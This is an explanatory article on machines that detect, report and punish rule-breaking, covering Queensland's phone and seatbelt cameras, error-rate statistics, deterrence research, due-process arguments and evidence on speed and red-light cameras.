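# AI systems that detect, report and punish human rule-breaking

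## How machines detect, report and punish rule-breaking

Automated enforcement is the use of a machine for any step from detecting a breach of a rule to punishing it. The rule may be a criminal law, a traffic regulation, a condition on a welfare payment, an employer's policy or a website's terms of service. Speed cameras, the most familiar example, are decades old and simply measure how fast a car is moving. Newer systems rely on classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort images, text or records into categories. Classifiers can detect breaches that a person once had to see or hear, such as a driver holding a phone or someone making a threat in a conversation.

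Few of these systems handle the whole process of detecting, reporting and punishing rule-breaking. Most automate one or two steps and leave the rest to people, so "AI enforcement" covers both a camera that reduces how much a police officer has to watch and a program that cuts off someone's income.

### Five steps from breach to penalty

Enforcement has the same five steps with or without machines: detecting an apparent breach, identifying the person responsible, reporting it to someone with authority to act, deciding whether the person broke the rule, and punishing them. A traffic officer who sees a driver texting can do nearly all of this at the roadside in ten minutes, and hears the driver's excuse while doing it. Automation divides the steps among different machines and offices and spreads them over days.

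At the detection step, a machine produces a flag, which is an unconfirmed indication that a person or event may have broken a rule. The table shows the usual arrangement in six settings, though practice varies a good deal within each.

| Setting | Detect | Identify | Report | Decide | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cameras | Machine | Machine, from the number plate | Machine | Officer | Agency, by posted fine |
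| Online moderation | Machine, or another user's complaint | Machine, from the account | Machine | Machine or staff | Machine removes the post or suspends the account |
| Workplace monitoring | Machine | Machine, from a login, badge or vehicle | Machine alerts a manager | Usually a manager | Usually a manager |
| Welfare checks | Machine compares records | Machine, from the claim | Machine | Staff, sometimes a machine | Agency demands money back or stops payment |
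| Policing | Victims, officers or a machine | Machine suggests a match | Machine alerts an officer | Courts | Courts and prisons |
| Chatbots | Machine scans conversations | Machine, from the account | Machine alerts company staff, who occasionally go to the police | Staff or a machine | Company closes the account |

Machines now do most of the detection. Policing is a partial exception, because the police often already know about the crime and want to identify the offender. Queensland's police, for instance, have been trialling facial recognition to cross-check images of possible offenders, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

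How cases are decided varies much more between settings. Automation is most complete where the breach and the penalty both occur within one computer system. A platform that scans a post can also delete it, without an officer, a mailed notice or a court. Welfare agencies can come close to this, since they hold the claimant's records and control the payments. Australia's federal Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with averaged tax data, calculated a supposed debt and sent a demand for payment, with little human checking. When consultants reviewed Queensland's phone-detection cameras, the state's information commissioner cited Robodebt's failure as a lesson in what happens when a law does not require robust human oversight (Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review*, 2022).

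### Recorder, witness, decision-maker, punisher

The same steps can also be sorted by the machine's role. A recorder keeps a trace of what happened but draws no conclusion from it. Examples are a dashcam, a server log and the device that stores a lorry's speed and driving hours. A witness reports a particular breach ("this driver is holding a phone"), and someone else may accept or reject the report. A decision-maker decides whether the person broke the rule. A punisher imposes the consequence by charging money, locking an account or docking pay.

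One machine can hold several of these roles and move between them without any change to its hardware. For example, adding a classifier to an old security camera turns it from a recorder into a witness. The roles matter because they determine when a mistake affects a person. If a witness is wrong, a sceptical human may still catch the error before anyone suffers for it. If a single program both decides and punishes, any correction comes after the penalty.

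Some machines make it impossible to break a rule, rather than punishing people who do. The legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2025) gives two examples in *Automated law enforcement*: an upload filter that stops illegal content from going online, and a car that runs only if the driver is fit and sober. A speed camera, by contrast, leaves the driver free to speed and pay a fine.

Prevention of this kind skips most of the five steps. An upload filter can work without identifying the user or reporting to anyone. The software still has to classify the file as forbidden, but that decision itself blocks the upload. A user whose lawful video is blocked receives no notice of an offence to contest, and has to find out why the video did not appear and then complain. Von Ungern-Sternberg warns against moving law enforcement from reaction to prevention without careful reflection, partly because a technical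 order would replace a legal order that rests on voluntary compliance and mutual trust.

### One phone camera, from image to fine

Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras are an unusually well-documented example of machines that record and provide evidence while people make the decisions. The state sent warning letters from July 2021 and began fining drivers that November.

The transport department chooses sites by analysing crash data, and a contractor runs the fixed and portable cameras. Radar triggers the camera, which takes several high-definition images of every passing vehicle, showing the number plate and the front seats. The camera also stores the time, place, direction and speed.

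Software inside the camera then examines the images. Acusensus, a company whose phone-detection cameras nearly half of the UK's police forces have tried or used, says its software gives each possible phone or seatbelt incident a confidence score. Someone has to choose a threshold score above which the software sends an image to a person. It drops the rest. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a phone half hidden by the steering wheel scores 0.6, and a wallet in another driver's hand scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.9 would miss the phone, while a threshold of 0.5 would catch it but also send on the image of the wallet. No threshold prevents both kinds of mistake unless the software scores every real phone above every wallet, so the operator has to choose which mistake to make more often. The company's public explanation doesn't give the threshold.

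If the software detects no possible offence, the system deletes the images, usually soon afterwards. Otherwise it crops the picture to the suspicious area and sends it over an encrypted link to one of the contractor's employees for review. In the process Acusensus describes for Britain, the reviewer sees no number plate and cannot make out the model of the car. The reviewer therefore judges the hands and lap before anyone knows whose they are, which is better for privacy and leaves less room for prejudice.

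Images that pass this check go to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two more people review them. The law requires a human officer to make the decision. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024) notes that the legislation behind the cameras also widened the offence. Drivers previously broke the law by using a phone in their hand; now they break it if the phone is in their hand or resting on any part of their body, whether or not it is switched on. This change made the officer's decision easier, because a still photograph is much better at showing where a phone is than whether the driver is using it.

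The revenue office's software uses the number plate to find the vehicle's details in the state registration database. Staff look up difficult cases by hand, such as cars from other states. The cameras do not capture or analyse biometric data, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, so the system identifies the vehicle's registered operator, who may not have been driving. A mailing house prints and posts the notice. The recipient can look at the images, then pay, name another driver, query the notice or go to court, where the images are used as evidence.

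A driver stopped by police could offer an excuse at the roadside, but a driver caught by a camera offers it after being accused. James Lister, who chairs the parliamentary committee that questioned the state's auditors, gave an example in the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025). Constituents had complained that police officers had for decades accepted a doctor's letter kept in the glove box as an excuse for not wearing a seatbelt, but that they needed a new form once the cameras came in. This is one politician's recollection of complaints, but it fits the system's design, because a camera cannot read a letter in a glove box. The exemption has to be on file beforehand or be raised in a dispute later.

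At launch, the penalty was A$1,033 and four demerit points for a phone offence and A$413 and three points for a seatbelt offence, with double points for a repeat offence within twelve months, according to the Motor Accident Insurance Commission's *Seatbelt and mobile phone detection cameras now live*. Points count towards losing a licence, and they can be assigned wrongly even when the photograph is sound. Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers* reports that 1,842 drivers wrongly received double points.

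The Queensland Audit Office published the number of cases at each stage for 2024, when the program ran nine portable devices and twelve fixed lanes.

| Stage | Cases in 2024 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Reviews by the contractor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

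The software is meant to reduce the work, and it removed 98.7% of it. But the contractor's staff rejected about 95% of the images that reached them. The auditors regard the large volume of human review as a deliberate way to check more of the software's output while its accuracy improves. The transport department also audits the results every week, and the findings are used to train the model.

### Reading the counts

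Four terms make figures like these easier to interpret. A false positive is a flag on someone who broke no rule. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the machine flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that involve a breach.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision, but the two can be very different, as one year of Queensland's figures shows. If we crudely assume that every fine was deserved and every rejected flag was a false positive, the software flagged roughly 2.6 million of about 208.3 million innocent cases, a false positive rate of 1.2%. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 114,000 out of 2.7 million, or about 4%. The two differ so much because the base rate was low. With about one fine for every 1,800 assessments, even a 1.2% error rate on the innocent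 majority produces about 23 false flags for each correct one.

The assumption is crude. A reviewer may reject an image because it is blurred, not because the driver was innocent, and the software can assess the same photograph more than once, so there may be more assessments than cars. The 4% also describes flags before human review, so it does not estimate how many fines were wrong. Nor do the counts measure false negatives, the offences that the software missed. In February 2025, a member of parliament asked for the false positive and false negative rates from the system's accuracy testing. The transport minister's answer to the Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025) gave neither rate and referred the matter to the Treasurer.

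In October 2026 an English regional government announced that an AI camera trial had spotted almost 19,000 driving violations in two weeks. The West Midlands Combined Authority's *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning* lists 19,145 "potential" offences, 17,225 involving seatbelts and 1,920 involving phones, from one site in Birmingham and one in Wolverhampton. Human operators checked the technology's accuracy on a sample of 8,024 images, but the announcement did not include the result, and nobody received a fine. Queensland's rejection rate may not apply to a different installation with a different threshold, but it is reason enough not to treat every flag as an offence.

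### Why the chance of punishment matters

The main argument for all this machinery is deterrence, a fall in rule-breaking because people expect punishment if they offend. The simplest model multiplies two numbers:

expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of penalty

A $300 fine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment costs the offender 30 cents per offence on average, which almost anyone would pay to answer a message. If the chance rises to 1 in 10, the same fine costs $30. A legislature could also reach $30 by leaving the chance at 1 in 1,000 and setting the fine at $30,000, but that would ruin a few unlucky people for something thousands of others did the same day. Cameras can raise the chance of punishment while the fine stays ordinary. The West Midlands fines about 2,000 motorists a year for using a phone at the wheel, and two cameras there flagged nearly that many potential phone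 offences in a fortnight. Even if most of those flags were wrong, the present chance of a fine must be very small.

The chance of being caught in the formula is the chance drivers believe they face. A camera that nobody knows about can raise a lot of money but deter no one until the notices start to arrive. That was a good reason for Queensland to advertise its cameras on television and send warning letters before the first fines.

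False positives are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. If a driver who uses a phone faces a chance *p* of a fine *F*, and a driver who doesn't faces a chance *q* of the same fine, then obeying the law saves a driver (*p* − *q*) × *F* on average. With a $300 fine, a 1 in 10 chance for the guilty and none for the innocent, obeying saves $30. If the innocent face a 1 in 20 chance, it saves only $15. If the system fines both groups at the same rate, obeying the law saves drivers nothing, however many fines it issues.

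## Three views on automated enforcement

People who argue about automated enforcement mostly take one of three positions. Supporters of wide use want machines to catch many more breaches than police officers, managers and moderators can. Due-process advocates, most of them legal scholars, would allow this only if the accused can see and contest the case against them. Opponents of perfect enforcement, a state in which machines punish or prevent every breach, think machines should not enforce certain rules, even if the machines never make a mistake.

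The positions overlap. A campaigner for speed cameras and a law professor who insists on a right of appeal may each accept what the other wants. Disagreements appear when a safeguard is expensive or lets some offenders go, or when a machine starts catching people for something the police have always ignored.

### The case for wide use

1. A modest penalty that people expect deters them better than a harsh one that they will probably escape.
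2. A machine applies the same test to every driver or worker, whereas officers and managers choose whom to stop or report.
3. Cameras can replace roadside police stops, some of which end in violence.
4. The people who gain most are those whom rule-breakers would otherwise hurt.
5. Therefore authorities should use machines widely to enforce rules, and keep the penalties modest.

Offenders seem to respond much more to the chance of punishment than to the size of the fine, although the simple formula for an expected penalty gives the two equal weight. In *Deterrence*, a review of decades of research, Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. This refines a claim about the certainty of punishment that the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria made more than 250 years ago. The National Institute of Justice, the US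 Justice Department's research agency, put Nagin's conclusion first in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), its list for policymakers.

Nagin's review covers several studies of much harsher punishment. David Lee and Justin McCrary followed offenders in Florida past their eighteenth birthday, when cases move to the adult courts and penalties rise sharply, and found a drop in offending so small that it could easily be chance. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent effect from longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. Under California's "three strikes" law, however, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found arrest rates about 20% lower among people who faced 25 years or more for one further serious conviction, though the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

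Short punishments can work well when people expect them. A randomised trial by David Weisburd and colleagues found that the imminent threat of even a brief stay in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. Nagin thinks a little punishment deters people, but adding years to an already long sentence has little or no further deterrent effect.

This is good evidence for modest penalties but only indirect evidence for cameras. Nagin's recommendations are mostly about hiring more police or deploying them better. Most drivers who are fined by post lose only money, but an arrest can also harm offenders in other ways, because friends, family and employers may find out. Nagin notes that this informal harm can far exceed the formal punishment.

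Nagin says that a penalty also has to be severe enough to deter, though it need not be draconian. Camera penalties in the United States are usually lighter than traditional penalties for the same offence, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices. The fine may be lower, or the offence may add no points and stay off the driver's record. The Fines and Fees Justice Center, a campaign group, cites evidence in its *2025 Legislative Roundup Part 4* that fines alone have little or no effect on behaviour. Studies of crashes near cameras can test that claim far more directly than studies of prison sentences.

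#### Equal treatment

GHSA argues that cameras can reduce unfairness in traffic enforcement because they "do not see race, nationality, gender or other unique characteristics". Marco Conner DiAquoi of Transportation Alternatives, a New York campaign group, similarly called for enforcement technology "that doesn't discriminate" in Streetsblog NYC (2020). The argument also applies to work, where a badge reader logs every late arrival but a manager might overlook a friend's lateness and report a rival's.

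A speed camera records 48 mph no matter who is driving, so the claim is true of the measurement. But the program can still treat drivers very unequally, because people choose where the cameras go, and a $100 fine that is a nuisance to one driver is a week's food to another. In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a study of Chicago's program from 2016 to 2019, Sutton and Tilahun warn that the number of tickets, the location of cameras and the structure of fines and fees may reinforce racial and economic inequality. GHSA also asks for careful placement.

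#### Fewer roadside stops

Police reformers like cameras for a different reason, which is the harm that police traffic stops can cause. Jordan Blair Woods (2021), in *Traffic Without the Police*, describes these stops as the most frequent contact between American police and civilians, and notes that officers disproportionately stop, search and arrest Black and Latino motorists. Some stops are fatal. The Vera Institute's *Investing in Evidence-Based Alternatives to Policing* (2021) cites the deaths of Philando Castile, stopped over an alleged broken taillight, and Daunte Wright, stopped over expired licence plates, both of whom were shot by police.

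The institute, which campaigns for criminal justice reform, recommends automated cameras as one of several replacements for police stops. It cites research that cameras reduce racial and gender disparities in stops and fine amounts, and says they are popular where cities have installed them, especially among Black drivers. Its conditions are that an agency other than the police runs the cameras, an oversight board monitors the number and type of tickets, and governments ban facial recognition software so that the cameras do not become a general surveillance tool. Woods is more cautious, calling automation a "partial solution" in The Appeal's *Key Challenges for Automated Traffic Enforcement*.

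Streetsblog USA's *Is Automated Enforcement Making U.S. Cities Safer or Just Raising Revenue* (2024) covers a report that objects that installing cameras doesn't stop police officers from pulling people over. The US Supreme Court allows pretextual stops, in which an officer uses a minor traffic violation as a reason to look for evidence of another crime. A city that adds cameras and changes nothing else therefore keeps these stops and also fines many more people.

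The Vera Institute's answer is to take away police authority to stop cars for minor violations. Berkeley, California, did roughly this in February 2021, when its council banned stops for anything but serious safety concerns. But the case for cameras then depends on a second, much more controversial reform. The proposal also divides the supporters of wide use, because GHSA wants automated enforcement to "augment — not replace" traditional enforcement. Road-safety officials and police reformers can support the same cameras while disagreeing about whether police should still make these stops.

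#### Victims

Crashes involving drivers who ran red lights killed 1,109 people in the United States in 2021, according to Insurance Institute for Highway Safety figures cited by the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA). Half of the dead were pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. Speeding-related crashes killed 12,151 people in 2022, or 29% of all traffic deaths. Jonathan Adkins, GHSA's chief executive, told AASHTO Journal that "safety cameras can help change that".

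Supporters have a political difficulty because a driver who is fined may complain to a legislator, while nobody can identify the pedestrian who would have died without the camera. This may partly explain why support varies so much among the states. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia have passed laws permitting speed cameras, while ten states have passed laws prohibiting them.

GHSA says that cameras are meant to deter offenders, not to catch them, so revenue will fall as drivers begin to comply. Whether revenue falls is a useful test of a program's motives, but it is weaker evidence of safety, since drivers may only have learned where to slow down.

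### The case for due process first

1. The state may take a person's money, benefits or liberty only if it tells the person why and gives them a fair chance to answer.
2. Programmers who turn a law into software make policy choices, and sometimes change the law by mistake, without a vote or public comment.
3. The accused cannot answer properly without knowing which rule the software applied, which facts it used and how often it is wrong.
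4. Therefore the state may punish by machine only if it discloses the reasons, tests the system and offers a hearing that can change the result.

Due process is the set of procedures the state owes a person before or after a penalty. In Crawford and Schultz's *Big Data and Due Process*, these include the rights to know the allegations, review and contest the evidence, be heard, and appeal.

In *Technological Due Process*, Danielle Keats Citron (2008) argues that software undermines these rights in a way that ordinary official error does not. American law has traditionally separated two kinds of government decision. When an official decides something about a particular person, that person can demand a hearing. When an agency makes a rule for everybody, it can't practically hold a hearing for each person, so it publishes a proposal and invites comments. Software combines the two kinds of decision.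 A programmer writes a rule into the code, the system applies it to thousands of people, and the public gets neither a chance to comment on the rule nor an adequate hearing about the result.

Citron's main example is Colorado's public benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, in violation of state law. Some errors favoured applicants, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in this period. It assessed claims rather than looking for offenders, but a system of fines also depends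 on someone translating the law into code correctly.

A hypothetical case shows why an ordinary hearing may not reveal such an error. A sixty-year-old woman loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's house and then lives on the streets. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the software does not classify her that way. Her caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded everyone who stays with relatives. The error may also have come from the caseworker's answer to a question about whether she was a "beggar". The Colorado software included that question although neither federal nor state policy required it.

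A hearing about the woman's circumstances can correct a caseworker's mistake about the facts, but it may miss a programmer's mistake in the rule, which will also cost other people in her position money. Colorado's system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision (an audit trail), so she cannot find out which kind of mistake to challenge.

Other problems make automated decisions harder to challenge. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months. Hearing officers tend to presume that a computer's answer is correct, a form of automation bias. An expert witness could explain how the software went wrong, but courts are unlikely to require the government to pay for one.

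Citron traces that reluctance to the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of an extra safeguard against the government's costs and other interests. In simplified form, a safeguard is worth having if:

reduction in the chance of error × loss from an error > cost of the safeguard

Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a fault in the code and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. The safeguard fails the test even if the expert is certain to find the error. But if the same fault affects 2,000 people, their combined loss is $6 million, far more than the expert's fee. Citron wants courts to consider the combined loss, because an error in code repeats across cases in a way that one caseworker's mistake doesn't.

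Most of Citron's remedies apply before anyone reaches a hearing. Every system should produce an audit trail. Agencies should generally publish the source code, although Citron allows possible exceptions for systems such as the "No Fly" list. Independent policy experts should write difficult hypothetical cases to test the software before launch, during its introduction and whenever the policy changes. Hearing officers should receive training in automation bias and explain in detail any reliance on the computer's decision.

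Citron still prefers well-implemented automation where consistency matters more than discretion, meaning an enforcer's freedom to overlook a breach or choose a milder response. She draws on a legal distinction between rules, which fix the outcome for a given set of facts, and standards, which require judgment. A 50 mph speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because what counts as reasonable depends on the rain, the traffic and perhaps whether a passenger is in labour. Citron argues that agencies should not automate standards, or policies that let people plead circumstances the software cannot anticipate.

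Citron also worries that agencies will choose crude policies because they are easier to program. Queensland's widened phone offence, which is easier to judge from a photograph, is a borderline case. The change was in legislation, so no unaccountable programmer was responsible for it, but the law still seems to have been written to suit the camera.

#### Tested error rates

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, extends the argument to accuracy. The *Mathews* test requires courts to consider the risk of error, which they cannot do sensibly if nobody has measured it. Garrett therefore considers testing under realistic conditions part of due process, not just good engineering. *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, by Garrett, Carriquiry and other lawyers, statisticians and researchers, told the National Institute of Justice that AI used in criminal justice needs adequate, transparent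 and independent testing. A vendor's assurance that its product is accurate would not meet that demand.

Garrett also wants systems that people can understand. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) criticise the use of "black box" AI in criminal cases. The workings of such AI are secret or too complex for people to follow. They propose a "glass box" instead, a model that shows which factors it relied on and how much weight it gave each. Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the case of Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after facial recognition software matched his image to surveillance footage. Arteaga eventually won an appeal over access to information about the software, but spent nearly four years in pre-trial detention.

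If interpretable models perform as well as black boxes, as Garrett claims, the government loses nothing by using them. If a black box is more accurate at some task, due-process advocates have to choose between fewer mistakes and mistakes that are easier to contest. The choice is hardest when the machine's output is itself important evidence, as a face match can be. A driver accused of holding a phone can contest the accusation more easily, because people can examine the photograph regardless of which software selected it.

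Due-process advocates also disagree about how freely agencies should adopt new tools. In a later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron and Ryan Calo accept that agencies need modern technology but argue that an agency should adopt a tool only if it enhances the agency's legitimacy. A tool that only saves money would fail this test. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on the harm of holding agencies back. They argue that decades of denying agencies legal flexibility and technical resources led to a crisis that now drives hasty technological fixes.

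The constitutional argument is limited because the US due-process clauses bind governments. They do not generally entitle workers to a hearing when a private employer docks their pay, or users when a company closes their chatbot account. The moral argument may apply just as well to these people, but they would need a contract or another law to enforce a right to a hearing.

### The case against perfect enforcement

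1. Legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that the police would miss some breaches and forgive others.
2. A machine that punishes every breach makes those laws harsher than legislators intended.
3. Therefore machines should not enforce some rules to the letter, even if they never accuse an innocent person.

Legal scholars took up this question in the 2000s, according to *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system that calls balls and strikes. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) hold a version of the view and want to deliberately preserve some inefficiency. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Noam Kolt (2026) expects AI agents with superhuman enforcement capacities to both strengthen and undermine institutions that depend on the rule of law.

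Better procedures do not answer this objection. Suppose a camera correctly records a driver doing 31 mph in a 30 mph zone, the driver sees the evidence, and an impartial officer upholds the fine. The due-process advocate may have no remaining complaint, but the opponent of perfect enforcement can still say that nobody should be fined for driving 1 mph over the limit.

### Where the three camps part

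These positions differ mainly on six questions. The first five are largely factual, and their answers may differ between roads, workplaces, welfare offices and chatbots.

1. **Does automated enforcement reduce rule-breaking and the harm it causes?** If it doesn't, supporters of wide use lose their main argument, and their opponents can reasonably describe many programs as a way to raise money. If it prevents many deaths, the other camps have to count those deaths as a cost of delay or leniency. Due-process advocates might then accept a quick launch with a hearing after the fine, rather than insist on every safeguard beforehand.

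2. **Does it treat people more equally?** Police reformers have most at stake here. They would have good reason to withdraw their support if cameras left police stops unchanged and sent most of the fines to people who could least afford them. Road-safety officials would more likely move the cameras or adjust the fines. Strong evidence of fairer treatment could win over some due-process advocates who fear biased officers more than faulty software.

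3. **How often do machines accuse the wrong person?** Frequent false accusations should worry supporters of wide use on their own terms, because fining innocent people reduces the benefit of obeying the law. A low error rate from independent testing would meet one of Garrett's demands and weaken the case for expensive extra safeguards. It would not remove the need for a hearing. Nor would it move opponents of perfect enforcement, whose argument already assumes a machine that makes no mistakes.

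4. **Do human review and appeals correct the errors?** If they do, supporters of wide use and due-process advocates can agree on most programs and argue only about the budget for reviewers. If review is as thin as it was in Australia's Robodebt scheme, due-process advocates should oppose punishment by that system until somebody fixes it. Supporters would then have to rely on the machine being accurate enough by itself, which is a much harder case to make.

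5. **Do people give up lawful conduct?** Lawyers call this a chilling effect: people avoid something legal because they fear being watched, misread or punished. A driver who no longer moves a wallet at the wheel has lost very little, but someone who stops asking a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may have lost a great deal. Large effects of that kind should make supporters of wide use more selective. They should also push due-process advocates towards banning some monitoring outright, because a person who kept quiet has no penalty to appeal against.

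6. **Should every breach be punished?** This is a moral question, and no error rate will settle it. Someone who answers yes has no reason to join the opponents of perfect enforcement. Someone who answers no can still support cameras for dangerous speeding, but has to say which breaches the machine should ignore and who gets to decide. A legislature could write the leniency into the law, an agency could set a tolerance in the software, or an officer could judge each case. Due-process advocates would be uneasy about a secret tolerance even when it helps the accused, since it is another rule that nobody voted for.

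## Whether road cameras reduce speeding and crashes

Speed cameras clearly reduce speeding on the stretch of road they cover. They probably prevent crashes and deaths there too, but this is harder to show, because serious crashes are rare and authorities often install cameras just after a run of them. Red-light cameras have a weaker record. In Houston they seem to have reduced one kind of crash but increased another.

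Many evaluations measure speed and leave crashes for later. Speed is a reasonable proxy because faster cars take longer to stop and hit harder. The City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023), written by researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children, cites a World Health Organization estimate that the risk of a fatal collision rises by 4–5% for every 1 km/h increase in average speed. A pedestrian has a 90% chance of surviving an impact below 30 km/h, but less than a 50% chance above 45 km/h. However, drivers may brake suddenly for a camera or speed up after passing it, so only a study that counts crashes can show whether cameras reduce them.

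### Why simple crash counts mislead

Authorities tend to put cameras at junctions where crashes have just peaked. Crashes there would usually fall the next year even without a camera, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. This makes cameras look more effective than they are.

Suppose a city has 1,000 identical junctions that average four crashes a year each. By chance, about 50 of them will have eight or more crashes in any given year. If the city installs cameras at those 50, those junctions would average about four crashes the next year even if the cameras had no effect. The city may then sincerely credit the cameras with more than halving crashes. An article in The Conversation warns that evaluations of speed cameras often ignore complications of this kind.

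One remedy is to compare the camera sites with sites that had an equally bad record but got no camera, since the bad luck should end at both. Another is to correct the "before" figure. A simple version of the usual correction, known as the empirical Bayes method, is:

expected crashes = *w* × average at similar sites + (1 − *w*) × the site's own count

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the site's own record is short or erratic. If a junction had eight crashes, similar junctions average four, and *w* is 0.5, we should expect six crashes there next year without a camera. If a camera goes up and the junction has five crashes, that is 38% fewer than before but only 17% fewer than expected.

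Researchers can also study cameras that voters or a legislature removed everywhere at once, because that decision doesn't depend on whether a particular junction has just had unusually many crashes. Chance affects average speeds much less than crash counts, because thousands of cars may pass a site in a day.

### Crashes near British cameras

Early studies consistently found that cameras reduced crashes and casualties, but the size of the reduction varied widely. Pilkington and Kinra reviewed 14 observational studies in *Effectiveness of speed cameras in preventing road traffic collisions and related casualties*. Near the cameras, the reductions ranged from 5% to 69% for collisions, 12% to 65% for injuries and 17% to 71% for deaths.

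Wilson, Willis and colleagues later reviewed 35 studies for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, in *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (2010). They called cameras worthwhile because the studies consistently reported lower speeds and fewer crashes, and the longer studies showed the improvement lasting or growing. But they judged the studies moderate in quality at best and too varied to combine into one estimate. The consistency is also weaker evidence than it seems, because regression to the mean would exaggerate the fall in crashes in every study that didn't correct for it.

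Cheng Keat Tang, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, studied records of individual accidents at about 2,500 camera sites across Great Britain. Between 1992 and 2016, cameras reduced accidents within 500 metres by 17–39% and deaths by 58–68%, according to LSE's *Speed cameras reduce road accidents and traffic deaths, according to new study* (2017). A separate analysis quoted in road.cc's *Could speed cameras save cyclist lives?* used methods designed to isolate cause and effect, and found that cameras reduced accidents by as much as 30% on average.

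Tang's *Do speed cameras save lives?* (2017) estimates that another 1,000 cameras would prevent about 1,130 collisions, 330 serious injuries and 190 deaths a year, with a net benefit of around £21 million. That is one life saved for every six collisions prevented, a very high ratio for ordinary road accidents. It makes sense only if the cameras also made many of the remaining crashes survivable. Lower speeds would do that, but deaths at any one site are so rare that I trust the collision estimate more.

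The benefit also fades quickly with distance. Tang found a slight increase in collisions more than 1.5 kilometres from the cameras. Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras reduce collisions and deaths, study finds* describes a possible "kangaroo" effect, in which drivers brake sharply before the camera and speed up after it. Tang says the reduction near the camera outweighs the increase further away. If so, Britain's cameras are worth having, but a study of only the nearest few hundred metres would overstate their value.

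### Houston's red-light cameras

Drivers can slow down gradually for a speed camera, but a red-light camera mostly affects what they do in the second or two after the light turns yellow. A driver who would otherwise have carried on may brake hard and be hit from behind. *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2020) tests whether this added danger cancels the benefit of fewer cars running the light.

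Houston's voters banned the cameras in a 2010 referendum, which made the city a good place to study their effects. Drivers lost the incentive to brake at every camera junction, whether or not crashes there had recently changed. Gallagher and Fisher used 12 years of police accident records that included the location of each accident. They found that the cameras had reduced side-on collisions, in which one car crosses another's path, but increased other kinds, especially rear-end ones. In a summary for LSE, they write that the cameras did not reduce the number of accidents and that injury rates did not change.

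The Houston police reached the opposite conclusion about the same ban. Streetsblog's *Crashes Doubled After Houston Banned Red Light Cameras* (2015) reported the department's figures as proof that the ban had been a mistake. But a raw count also includes the effects of everything else that raised crashes over those years, so Gallagher and Fisher's result deserves more weight. Side-on crashes tend to be more dangerous than rear-end ones, so the cameras could still have been worthwhile, but the unchanged injury rate is evidence against that.

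Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019. Gallagher told the American Economic Association that the cameras could still work at junctions with many side-on collisions "year after year". That condition would also exclude junctions where collisions had been high only by chance. For most junctions, Gallagher prefers a change of layout, such as a roundabout.

### San Francisco's first 18 months

San Francisco switched on speed cameras at 33 locations in March 2025 and started issuing fines that August. Before installing them, the city laid pneumatic tubes across the road at every site to record speeds independently of the cameras. It has repeated the tube surveys every quarter, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026).

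After a year of speed cameras in San Francisco, the share of drivers going at least 10 mph over the limit had fallen from 11% to 2%, according to the city's transportation agency, SFMTA, in *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (2026). Tingson's *San Francisco speed cameras reduce dangerous speeding by 84%, city says* (2026) reports an 84% reduction in dangerous speeding by 18 months. The agency's director called the program an "amazing success" in Chinn's *SFMTA report shows automated speed enforcement cameras are reducing speeds* (2026).

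The fall is too large to put down to luck or the time of year. Other Californian evidence also suggests that cameras reduce speeding. OakDOT's *Oakland Speed Safety Cameras* (2026) describes a before-and-after study of the cameras that Oakland launched in January, and *More Evidence San Francisco's Enforcement Cameras Reduce Speeding* (Rudick, 2026) puts San Francisco's reduction at 70%. But these figures compare each site with its own past, so they don't show whether drivers also slowed down on other streets or sped up a few blocks later.

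San Francisco's claim about repeat offenders is weaker. About 63% of vehicle owners there who receive a notice don't receive another, which the agency takes as a sign that one notice is enough for most drivers. That may be true, but someone who sped on one unusual day, or was visiting the city, probably wouldn't have been caught again anyway. This is the same regression to the mean that occurs at junctions. A better test would be to compare drivers just over the speed that triggers a notice with drivers just under it, and see which group speeds less in the following months.

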